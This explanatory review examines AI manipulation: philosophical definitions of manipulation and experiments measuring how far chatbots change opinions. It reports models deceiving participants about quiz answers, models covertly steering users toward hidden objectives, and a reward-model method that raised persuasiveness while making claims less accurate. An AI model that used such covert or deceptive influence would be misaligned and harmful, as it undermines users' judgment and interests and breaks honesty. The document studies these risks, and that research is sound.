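# AI manipulation as a category of harm, and the effect of humanlike appearance and physical bodies

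## What manipulation is and how it differs from persuasion

Manipulation is influence that works by getting around or weakening a person's judgment. People have always manipulated one another, and AI systems that converse with the public can now do it too, or something very like it. A chatbot may persuade a user with facts and arguments that the user can check and reject. It may also manipulate the user by flattering them, playing on a fear, or keeping their attention away from the fact that matters most.

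Researchers dispute whether influence that bypasses people's judgment is a harm in itself or only a route to other harms, such as fraud. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists influence and manipulation under malicious use, and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks. Leading developers have made opposite decisions about whether to give manipulation its own category in their safety rules. Another dispute is whether a warm voice, a handsome avatar or a robot in the room makes manipulation a different problem or only makes it more effective. Both disputes depend on what counts as manipulation, which philosophers define in several incompatible ways.

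### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion in the wide sense is any influence, fair or unfair, aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Advertisements and threats both qualify. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way and treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses "persuasion" only for rational persuasion and calls the wider class "influence", because the wide sense makes it hard to explain how persuasion turns from a good thing into a bad one.

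Susser and colleagues use the example of a car dealership to distinguish persuasion, coercion and deception. The manager wants her sales staff to work late. If she argues that shoppers stay out longer on summer evenings, so late hours would bring more commission, she is using rational persuasion, because the staff can examine her facts and reasons and reject them. Susser and colleagues also count an offer of overtime pay as persuasion, since the staff can weigh it and decline. If she threatens their jobs, or in the extreme case holds a gun to their heads, she coerces them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option. Coercion leaves the victims' understanding intact and even depends on it, since someone who did not grasp the threat would have no motive to obey. If the manager has no authority to fire anyone, or the gun is a fake, she deceives the staff, because they base their decision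 on a false belief that she deliberately caused.

Nudging is a gentler form of influence. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term for arranging the setting of a choice so that it shifts people's behaviour predictably, without forbidding any option or much changing the economic incentives. A cafeteria manager nudges customers by putting the healthier dishes at eye level. A surgeon nudges a patient by saying that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate, knowing that "10 per cent fatality" would put more patients off. Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative.

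None of this quite captures what people mean when they complain that someone manipulated them. Suppose a couple are arguing, and one of them knows that the other still feels guilty about something from the week before. Quietly mentioning it may weaken the other's resolve. The remark can be true, contain no threat and leave every option open, yet still change how the partner decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, opens with ten tactics of this sort, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and making people doubt their own judgment. Some rely on trickery and others on open pressure, which is the main reason a single definition has been so hard to find.

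### Three rival definitions

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. It affects someone's decisions without their conscious awareness, or in a way that undermines the assumptions they normally rely on to notice such influence. They argue for this definition largely through two examples. In the first, a person loves martinis but should not drink, and their friends tempt them by showing them the best ones. The friends are a bad influence but an open one, so the drinker can weigh the temptation like any other consideration. In the second, the friends know that the drinker worries about gaining weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker is likely to see them, and the drinker stays sober. On this account, only the friends who post the articles are manipulating, even though they lead the drinker to a decision the drinker would consider better.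 The drinker is only partly the author of that decision, because they unknowingly followed someone else's plan.

Sunstein objects that hiddenness is too vague a test, since few people who see a graphic warning on a cigarette packet know the psychology that makes it effective. Susser and colleagues answer that a rough understanding is enough for an influence not to count as hidden. Smokers can tell that health officials want them to stop and are using disgust as well as information. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to print the warnings, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers.

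A harder objection to answer is that plenty of manipulation happens openly. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) borrows the case of a father who spends a weekend telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She knows what he is doing, but feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another case, an expert in online advertising notices that she keeps seeing ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She recognises the technique and still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Susser and colleagues reply to cases like the father's that a person who cannot resist an open influence has been coerced, and that a person who can resist but gives in has simply acted on bad reasons. This reply preserves the definition, but few people would describe a guilt trip as either a threat or an argument.

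Klenk's deeper worry is that the hidden-influence view makes the wrong depend on how alert the victim is. If a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, then on this view no manipulation took place. Klenk adds that the view could lead governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators. Susser and colleagues, who defend the view, have a partial answer. They call manipulation a "success concept", one that applies only where the attempt works, but they also describe manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The salesman engaged in such a practice even though he failed.

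In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a language model that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some of them saw notices during the conversation that named the model's tactics and hidden incentives. Their beliefs shifted 78 per cent less toward the model's objective than those of people who saw no notices. Much of the model's influence probably depended on concealment. The result cannot settle whether manipulation has to be concealed, though, because the notices also explained how the tactics worked and what harm might follow, which would give people reasons to resist even an influence they had already noticed.

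Klenk's own definition does not require concealment and treats manipulation as a kind of carelessness. A person manipulates others by trying to get them to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method used reveals to them any reasons for doing so. The influencer is careless in this sense if they would have picked the same method even if it revealed no reasons. For example, a company with a meditation app might send reminders because they show users why a pause would do them good. If it would send the same reminders even if they didn't show this, because they raise engagement, it is manipulating its users.

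This definition covers open guilt trips as well as secret ones, but it also covers much else, since parents of small children often use whatever works and sellers seldom aim to reveal a buyer's reasons. Klenk accepts this and treats manipulation as a neutral term, so showing which cases are wrong takes a separate argument. This is a drawback for anyone who wants the word to name a harm, because the definition identifies the conduct without explaining the harm.

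Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation by the state of mind that the manipulator tries to produce. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it only when it is relevant. A desire should agree with what the person thinks there is most reason to do. An emotion should suit the situation and draw attention to whatever is most important in it. A person acts manipulatively by trying to move one of someone else's levers away from its ideal setting. This includes lying, but also distracting someone with true remarks. For example, Jack says nothing false when he brings up lay-offs at Jill's firm while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, but he hopes that her anxiety about the lay-offs will make her give way. Another of Noggle's cases is an advertiser who tells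 no outright lies but creates the impression that owning a certain car makes a person the epitome of youth and sex appeal.

Noggle lets the influencer's own view determine the ideal setting, so influence is manipulative only if the influencer believes it leads the other person astray. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear may therefore not be acting manipulatively, a result Noggle accepts. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, imagines an egoist, Egon, who is convinced that other people's minds are in their ideal state whenever they serve his interests. On Noggle's account, Egon could deceive people and play on their emotions without manipulating them. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard, under which Egon's beliefs would not excuse him. But applying that standard requires deciding which emotion suits a situation, and reasonable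 people disagree about that.

Nagging and emotional blackmail fit this account badly, since the target need not end up with any faulty belief or feeling. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026) returns to a theory from a 2025 book that was meant to close this gap. On that theory, a person who gives in to nagging makes a mistake of choice rather than belief, because they act against their own better judgment. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle concedes that it remains to be seen whether pressure works this way. Shlomo Cohen thinks the search for a definition is misguided. In Cohen's view, cases of manipulation share a loose set of features to varying degrees, and no sharp line separates them from innocent influence.

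### A robot that tells only the truth

Suppose an electrical shop uses a robot to sell extended warranties on washing machines. Everything the robot tells customers is true and relevant, including the price, the terms of the cover and how often the machines break down. But its maker tested a dozen faces and voices and kept the pair that made customers least wary, so that they asked fewer questions before paying. The definitions differ on whether this is manipulation, and they differ further when the details change.

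| Account | The robot as described | A sign tells customers why the maker chose the face | The maker sincerely thinks customers are too wary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulation, if customers could not easily guess what the face is for | Not manipulation | Still manipulation |
| Careless influence | Manipulation | Still manipulation | Still manipulation |
| Faulty mental state, by the maker's own ideals | Manipulation, if the maker thinks the customers' caution was sensible | Still manipulation, if the maker expects the face to dull their attention anyway | Not manipulation |
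| Faulty mental state, by an objective standard | Depends on whether the caution was sensible | Depends on whether the face still dulls sensible caution | Depends on whether the maker is right |
| Pressure | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

On the hidden-influence account, whether the robot's face manipulates shoppers depends on what they already assume. Most assume that a shop wants its staff to look pleasant, so a friendly face is no more hidden an influence than a warning on a cigarette packet, but they don't expect that somebody measured how much each face would suppress their questions. A sign telling them this would end the manipulation on this account, because the influence would no longer be hidden, even if the face influenced shoppers exactly as before. For Klenk, the face would still be manipulative, because it reveals no reason to buy a warranty and the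 maker did not choose it in order to reveal one.

By the same reasoning, though, a shop that hires a charming human assistant would be manipulating its customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the similar example of people who dress up for a job interview to make an impression. The outfit is poor evidence of what they are like from day to day, yet it would be odd to call them manipulative. Noggle's levers suggest one way to tell the cases apart. The robot's face works by making customers pay less attention to things they need to know, whereas a smart suit may win the interviewer's goodwill without making the interviewer less alert.

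Noggle argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a particular influence can be wrong even when some influence is unavoidable. He gives the example of a job applicant on a packed subway train, where everyone is bound to bump into everyone else. The applicant uses the crush to push a rival out of the door just as it closes, and the inevitable bumping does not excuse the push. Noggle is replying to defenders of nudges, who argue that a surgeon has to present the figures in one form or another. His reply would also apply to the maker, who might answer that a robot must have some face, so there can be nothing wrong in choosing one.

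A better defence would be that people are needlessly suspicious of robots and that a reassuring face helps them listen. If that were true of these customers, the maker would not count as manipulative by an objective standard. But judged by its own ideals, the maker would not count as manipulative whether or not the claim was true, which is Werner's complaint about Egon applied to a company.

### Influence without an intention

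An algorithm could also have picked the face instead of a person, by trying thousands of variants on real customers and keeping the ones that sold the most warranties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses such a program, which varies a platform's interface and selects whatever increases some target behaviour. It could easily settle on influences that anyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Susser and colleagues require that somebody intend the influence to be hidden, so on a strict reading the influences the algorithm finds fall outside their definition.

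One could say that manipulation does not require intention, or that it does and machines therefore don't manipulate. Noggle expects many readers to find both responses unappealing. Some philosophers instead say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like". Human cases also suggest that requiring a conscious plan is too strict. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim at getting one's way while being reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty, and seem designed to, though Joan has no conscious wish to do so. If Joan manipulates her family, the lack of a conscious plan is not enough to show that software doesn't manipulate.

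It is easier to attribute carelessness to a machine than scheming. Klenk even suggests that machines may only be able to influence people carelessly, because a system that cannot understand causes can hardly understand what makes something a reason. Language models that give reasons at length have made the premise of this 2021 argument much harder to defend. But producing reasons does not show that a model chooses a method of influence because that method reveals reasons to people.

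Experimenters mostly avoid having to establish a model's intentions. Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user, and note that training that rewards agreeable answers can produce it without anyone giving a malicious instruction. Akbulut and colleagues look for manipulative cues in what a model writes. For a product on sale, the most workable view may be another that Noggle mentions, which traces the manipulation to a designer who did not take enough care to prevent it, because investigators can inspect a company's plans and test results in a way they cannot inspect a model's intentions, if it has any.

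### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong of trying to manipulate someone, which means treating their judgment as an obstacle, and it occurs whether or not the attempt succeeds. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interest. A customer who buys the robot's warranty and later makes a large claim on it may have suffered no outcome harm, but there was still process harm because the maker set out to weaken the customer's judgment.

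In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) acknowledge that manipulation can cost people money but consider the damage to their autonomy deeper. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two objections to manipulation. The Kantian objection is that it insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. The welfarist objection is that it replaces the choices of people who know their own lives with those of outsiders who probably know less, so the decisions tend to turn out worse. The welfarist objection therefore gives even someone who cares only about results a reason to worry about the process.

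The strongest evidence for process harm is the discomfort that well-meant manipulation causes. Noggle's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away probably does right on balance, but an honest method would have been better if one was available. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a reason against it, which other reasons may outweigh. If injury to the victim were the only objection to manipulation, there would be no objection to what the friend did.

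Sarah Buss, however, argues that manipulation does not take away autonomy, since it normally leaves the choice to the target, and that much of ordinary life, including courtship, would be impossible without it. Sophie Gibert holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. If Gibert is correct, there is no separate process harm, and anyone who objects to the warranty robot has to say which right it violated. But it is difficult to find an independently plausible right behind every wrongful case, as Gibert's view requires.

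The division also affects what researchers can measure. A model's propensity is how often it uses manipulative tactics, and its efficacy is how much its attempts change what people believe or do. Akbulut and colleagues used propensity as a stand-in for process harm and efficacy as a stand-in for outcome harm, and measured them separately in experiments with 10,101 people. This method has a limit for machines with faces. A search of the warranty robot's transcripts for manipulative language would find nothing, because its maker put the manipulation into the face and voice.

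### Bodies, presence and compliance

The robot differs from a text chatbot in several ways, which experiments can vary one at a time. Embodiment means having a body, either a physical one or one drawn on a screen. Physical presence means being in the same room as the person. An animated bank clerk on a website has embodiment without physical presence, and so does the warranty robot when a customer talks to it over a video link. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. It does not require a body, since people can anthropomorphize a line of text signed with a first name. If people yield more to a robot in the room than to a chatbot, the cause might therefore be the robot's face, its physical presence or its humanlike manner.

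Compliance means doing what an agent asks or advises, and it can differ from what people say about the agent. A shopper may like and fully trust a robot that sells warranties but not buy the warranty, or find the robot creepy and buy the warranty anyway. Akbulut and colleagues allowed for this gap by asking participants for their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then separately offering them the chance to commit to a course of action and put money behind it. A questionnaire about how much people like or trust a robot cannot by itself establish that the robot changes what they do.

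## How far conversational AI changes minds

Most of the large experiments on AI persuasion use text alone, so the persuader has no face, voice or body. Their results give a baseline for judging whether appearance or physical presence makes AI more persuasive. In nearly all of them, researchers instruct a language model to persuade people of an assigned position and then measure what those people think or do. The instructions rarely rule out unfair methods, so the results cover persuasion in general, not just manipulation.

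### The size of the effect

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and also published in *Science*. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten rounds of messages with one of 19 models, and then rated the statement again. The experiments covered 707 issues and more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, and the researchers compared the results with a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion 9.4 points toward the model's side, or 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

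Views of presidential candidates moved less. In a *Nature* paper of December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to the press release *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2025). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that, on a 100-point scale, the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points. The largest shift was among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, according to *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political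 Persuasion* (Scientific American). This is probably because most Americans had made up their minds about Trump and Harris well before the election, but few had a settled view on psychedelics.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots directly with adverts. They tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. One question was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Conversations with the models raised the share of people in favour by 20 percentage points on average, against 13.5 points for a video in which a person made the case. These figures are changes in the share of supporters, so they are not comparable with average movements on a 100-point scale. The comparison was also uneven, because the video lasted a minute at most,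 while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words and could answer objections.

### Models against human persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested whether people given the same time and a reason to try could persuade as well as a chatbot. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took a quiz and the rest acted as persuaders. Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct ones. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, without knowing which. The persuader had to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

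Quiz takers complied with Claude 67.5 per cent of the time and with human persuaders 59.9 per cent of the time. The gap was wider when the persuader argued for a wrong answer (45.7 against 35.4 per cent) than for a right one (88.6 against 85.1 per cent). People who worked alone got 70.2 per cent of the questions right. Claude's honest advice raised this to 82.4 per cent and its deceptive advice lowered it to 55.1 per cent. Wrong answers cost quiz takers money, so the drop in accuracy is a small but direct measure of outcome harm.

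Claude's advantage over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, mainly because people became harder to mislead. Quiz takers who had seen through one of Claude's wrong answers followed its later advice less often, but seeing through a human persuader had no such effect. In a follow-up experiment, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, clearly outperformed the earlier human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers.

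*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. The gap was 0.02 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual results spread, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But there were few studies, and the choice of model, the design of the conversation and the subject together explained about 82 per cent of the variation between their results. The pooled average is therefore a poor guide to what the strongest models can do in live conversation.

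*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger opponents. The models raised agreement with UK policy proposals by about 13 points compared with a chat about a non-political topic. Ordinary online workers raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had picked the issues themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. After coaching sessions in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7 points. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

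### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their 2025 experiments to find out which features of a model affect how persuasive it is. The features included size, measured by the computing power used in initial training, and post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds. The researchers tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. In one, they trained a chatbot to imitate some of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. In the other, they trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model chose which one to send.

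| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power | +1.6 points | Higher, among models with identical post-training |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Reward model choosing replies, for open Llama models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, for open Llama models | +0.3 points, not statistically significant | +4.9 points |
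| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −16 points, for the March 2025 GPT-4o |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so OpenAI's ordinary post-training increased the model's persuasiveness more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A Llama model small enough to run on a laptop also became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o when a reward model chose its replies. Safeguards on the largest commercial models would not stop someone from building a persuasive chatbot this way.

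The number of factual claims a model made accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between all the experimental conditions, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The researchers gave models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or use "deep canvassing", a technique canvassers use to draw out people's own experiences. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best. Appeals to moral values and deep canvassing did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

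This correlation alone does not prove that the claims persuaded people, since a model that can supply more facts may also argue better in other ways. The contest with expert humans provides stronger evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the model to the debaters' pace, so that it wrote about 55 words every 92 seconds instead of nearly 300 words at once. It then made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. People rated the slower model's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, but found it more human. Shortening a message removes more than facts, but across the experiments persuasion was more closely associated with the number of claims than with the number of words.

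Chen and colleagues did not find the same benefit when they gave their models the fact-based instruction from the 2025 experiments. Overall, it worked no better than a plain instruction to persuade. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. People changed their minds most in conversations where the chatbot urged them to act, for instance by contacting a representative. That may be partly because a chatbot is more likely to suggest action to someone who is already changing their mind. Chen and colleagues also question an experiment by Lin's team in which chatbots became far less persuasive when they were barred from using facts. They argue that such a ban could make a model argue worse in general.

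Sounding confident may also make AI more persuasive. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more than people did, and that this partly explained its advantage. But in the contest with expert humans, the models used fewer such words than their opponents and still won. Factual density remains the best-supported explanation for changes in political opinion, although telling a model to supply more facts does not make every model more persuasive.

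### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims that chatbots made in the 2025 experiments, and it rated 81 per cent as accurate. They had first confirmed that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Most of the changes that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Under those settings, chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation instead of about 6, and 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16 per cent.

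David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing them. If so, the false claims are a by-product of supplying so many facts, not what makes the model persuasive. One of the 2025 experiments supports this. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive.

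False claims also seem to hurt the persuader very little. In the contest with expert humans, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that, in Lin's experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had instructed them to stick to the facts.

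### Does personalisation help?

The 2025 experiments offer little support for the common fear that AI will study each person and find the argument that person cannot resist. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases nine further details such as age, gender and party. They also trained models on such information. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

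Other researchers have found that tailoring works. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues showed participants AI-written political messages that did or did not match their ideology. Participants rated the matching messages as more persuasive and were willing to give more to politicians who used them, by about $2 out of $100 for each standard deviation of difference in how liberal the participants were.

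These findings conflict less than they seem to. Matz and colleagues compared messages suited to the reader's politics with messages suited to the opposite politics, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of the mismatched ones. The 2025 experiments compared personalised arguments with ordinary ones, which is the choice a campaign would face. People can also rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds.

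Neither approach captures what happens as a chatbot gathers information about someone over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Canfer Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people seek advice from a model every day for five days. Some used a model that remembered earlier conversations or had information about them from a survey. Personalisation changed people's attitudes and behaviour in seeking advice and sharing information. It could therefore matter by changing what people ask and tell a chatbot, even if it makes any single argument little more persuasive.

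### How long the effects last

Some of the change lasts for weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect lasted that long in the US election experiment. Most of the change disappears over longer periods. In the study that compared models with expert human persuaders, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when participants were contacted again after five to ten months, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation seems to have a small long-term effect at most, so lasting influence would probably depend on repeated contact.

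### Persuasion in ordinary use

The people in these experiments were mostly paid online volunteers, who may not be typical of the public. Many seem to have been interested, since participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two rounds but stayed for seven on average. In the contest with expert humans, the models' advantage was statistically clear in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups, but people who would never agree to debate politics with a chatbot might react differently. The volunteers also had a topic chosen for them, which is not how most people use a chatbot.

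Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied AI persuasion when users choose the topic. They built an AI assistant, which 3,160 registered voters from three US states used for a month before the experiment. For the next eight weeks, some participants had an assistant that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a separate chatbot.

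The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert persuasion would produce a swing of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a swing of 21.

The assistant had few openings to raise basic income and did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. In the covert group, 40 per cent of people never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. This only partly explains the small effect, because even among people the arguments did reach, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with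 212 in the open conversation. People in the covert group were more likely to think the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

The study does not rule out stronger covert influence. Velez and colleagues told the assistant to be restrained and changed only its instructions, but a company could also train a model to persuade. However, they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably created more openings for influence than normal use would. Elections and voting made up only about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

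Political opinions may be unusually hard to influence covertly, because people seldom ask chatbots about politics. A customer who asks a shop's AI assistant whether to buy a warranty gives it a chance to persuade them, as did the people who sought advice from the model with a hidden objective in the experiment by Smith and colleagues. The field result is therefore good evidence against fears of chatbots quietly changing political opinion, but weaker evidence about advice on shopping, money or health.

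### Information and pressure

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving facts about the issue changed opinions most but increased signing least, by 16.2 points. A combined strategy, which could also draw on emotion, anticipated regret and step-by-step commitment, increased signing by 23.7 points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so these methods may have worked mainly by getting sympathisers to act.

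Facts about what an action will achieve can still move people to take it. In the contest with expert humans, Claude Opus 4.6 raised money for Save the Children using facts about what a donation would do. Compared with a non-political chat, it increased donations by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers increased them by 7 pence.

For changes of opinion, though, most of the measured effect comes from information, some of it false, rather than emotional pressure. Adina Roskies, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that it is encouraging that evidence persuades people better than emotion does, but bad news that apparent facts sway people whether or not those facts are accurate. Whether this influence is manipulation depends partly on why making many claims is persuasive. More claims may make people more likely to encounter an argument that matters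 to them, which would be rational persuasion if the claims were true and people could check them. But people may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. A model could then bypass their judgment by making many claims, even if every claim were true. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell from their data which explanation is right.

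## Measuring manipulation separately from persuasion

A change of opinion does not show whether the persuader argued fairly. To measure manipulation, researchers have to record the tactics a model uses as well as what people do afterwards. They also need to compare a model that manipulates with one that pursues the same goal by ordinary argument. Akbulut and colleagues did this in a Google DeepMind study published in March 2026. Their results suggest that a model can manipulate much more often without persuading many more people, although less evidence supports this finding than the size of the study implies.

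### How the DeepMind experiments worked

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants gave an initial opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups.

In the explicit steering group, people chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative tactics. In the non-explicit steering group, the model had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Instead of talking to a model, people in the control group turned over flip cards on a screen, each with a short argument or review. The cards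 also favoured one side, so the experiments compare a biased conversation with biased reading, not with balanced information.

Participants then gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate some or all of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser, and either keep an extra dollar or stake it on the split they had chosen. In the health experiments, they compared two food supplements. For example, one sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes but often left people groggy, while the other was slower but had few side effects. They could ask to speak to a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had made up the campaign groups, funds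 and supplements, and debriefed the participants afterwards.

There were two measures of belief. People who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards counted as having changed sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who began neutral, or already leaned the intended way, counted as having strengthened their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who started at 60 would have to reach 80, so this measure ignores the small shifts that make up much of the average effect in political persuasion experiments.

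### The size of the effects

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In an invented example, 40 per cent of people change sides after talking to the AI and 25 per cent do so after reading the cards. The odds are 40/60, or 0.667, for the AI and 25/75, or 0.333, for the cards, which gives an odds ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the AI did no better than the cards. The share of people who changed sides is only 1.6 times as high with the AI as with the cards, so an odds ratio of 2 does not mean that twice as many people changed sides.

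Each cell in the table gives the odds ratio for the model with manipulative instructions, then the odds ratio for the model with only a goal. Bold marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | **2.10** / **1.83** | **3.44** / **3.05** | **1.42** / 0.79 |
| Strengthened their view | **1.46** / **1.39** | **4.76** / **3.53** | 1.04 / **0.73** |
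| Signed a petition or asked for advice | **1.34** / **1.25** | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | **1.52** / **1.38** | 1.16 / 1.02 |

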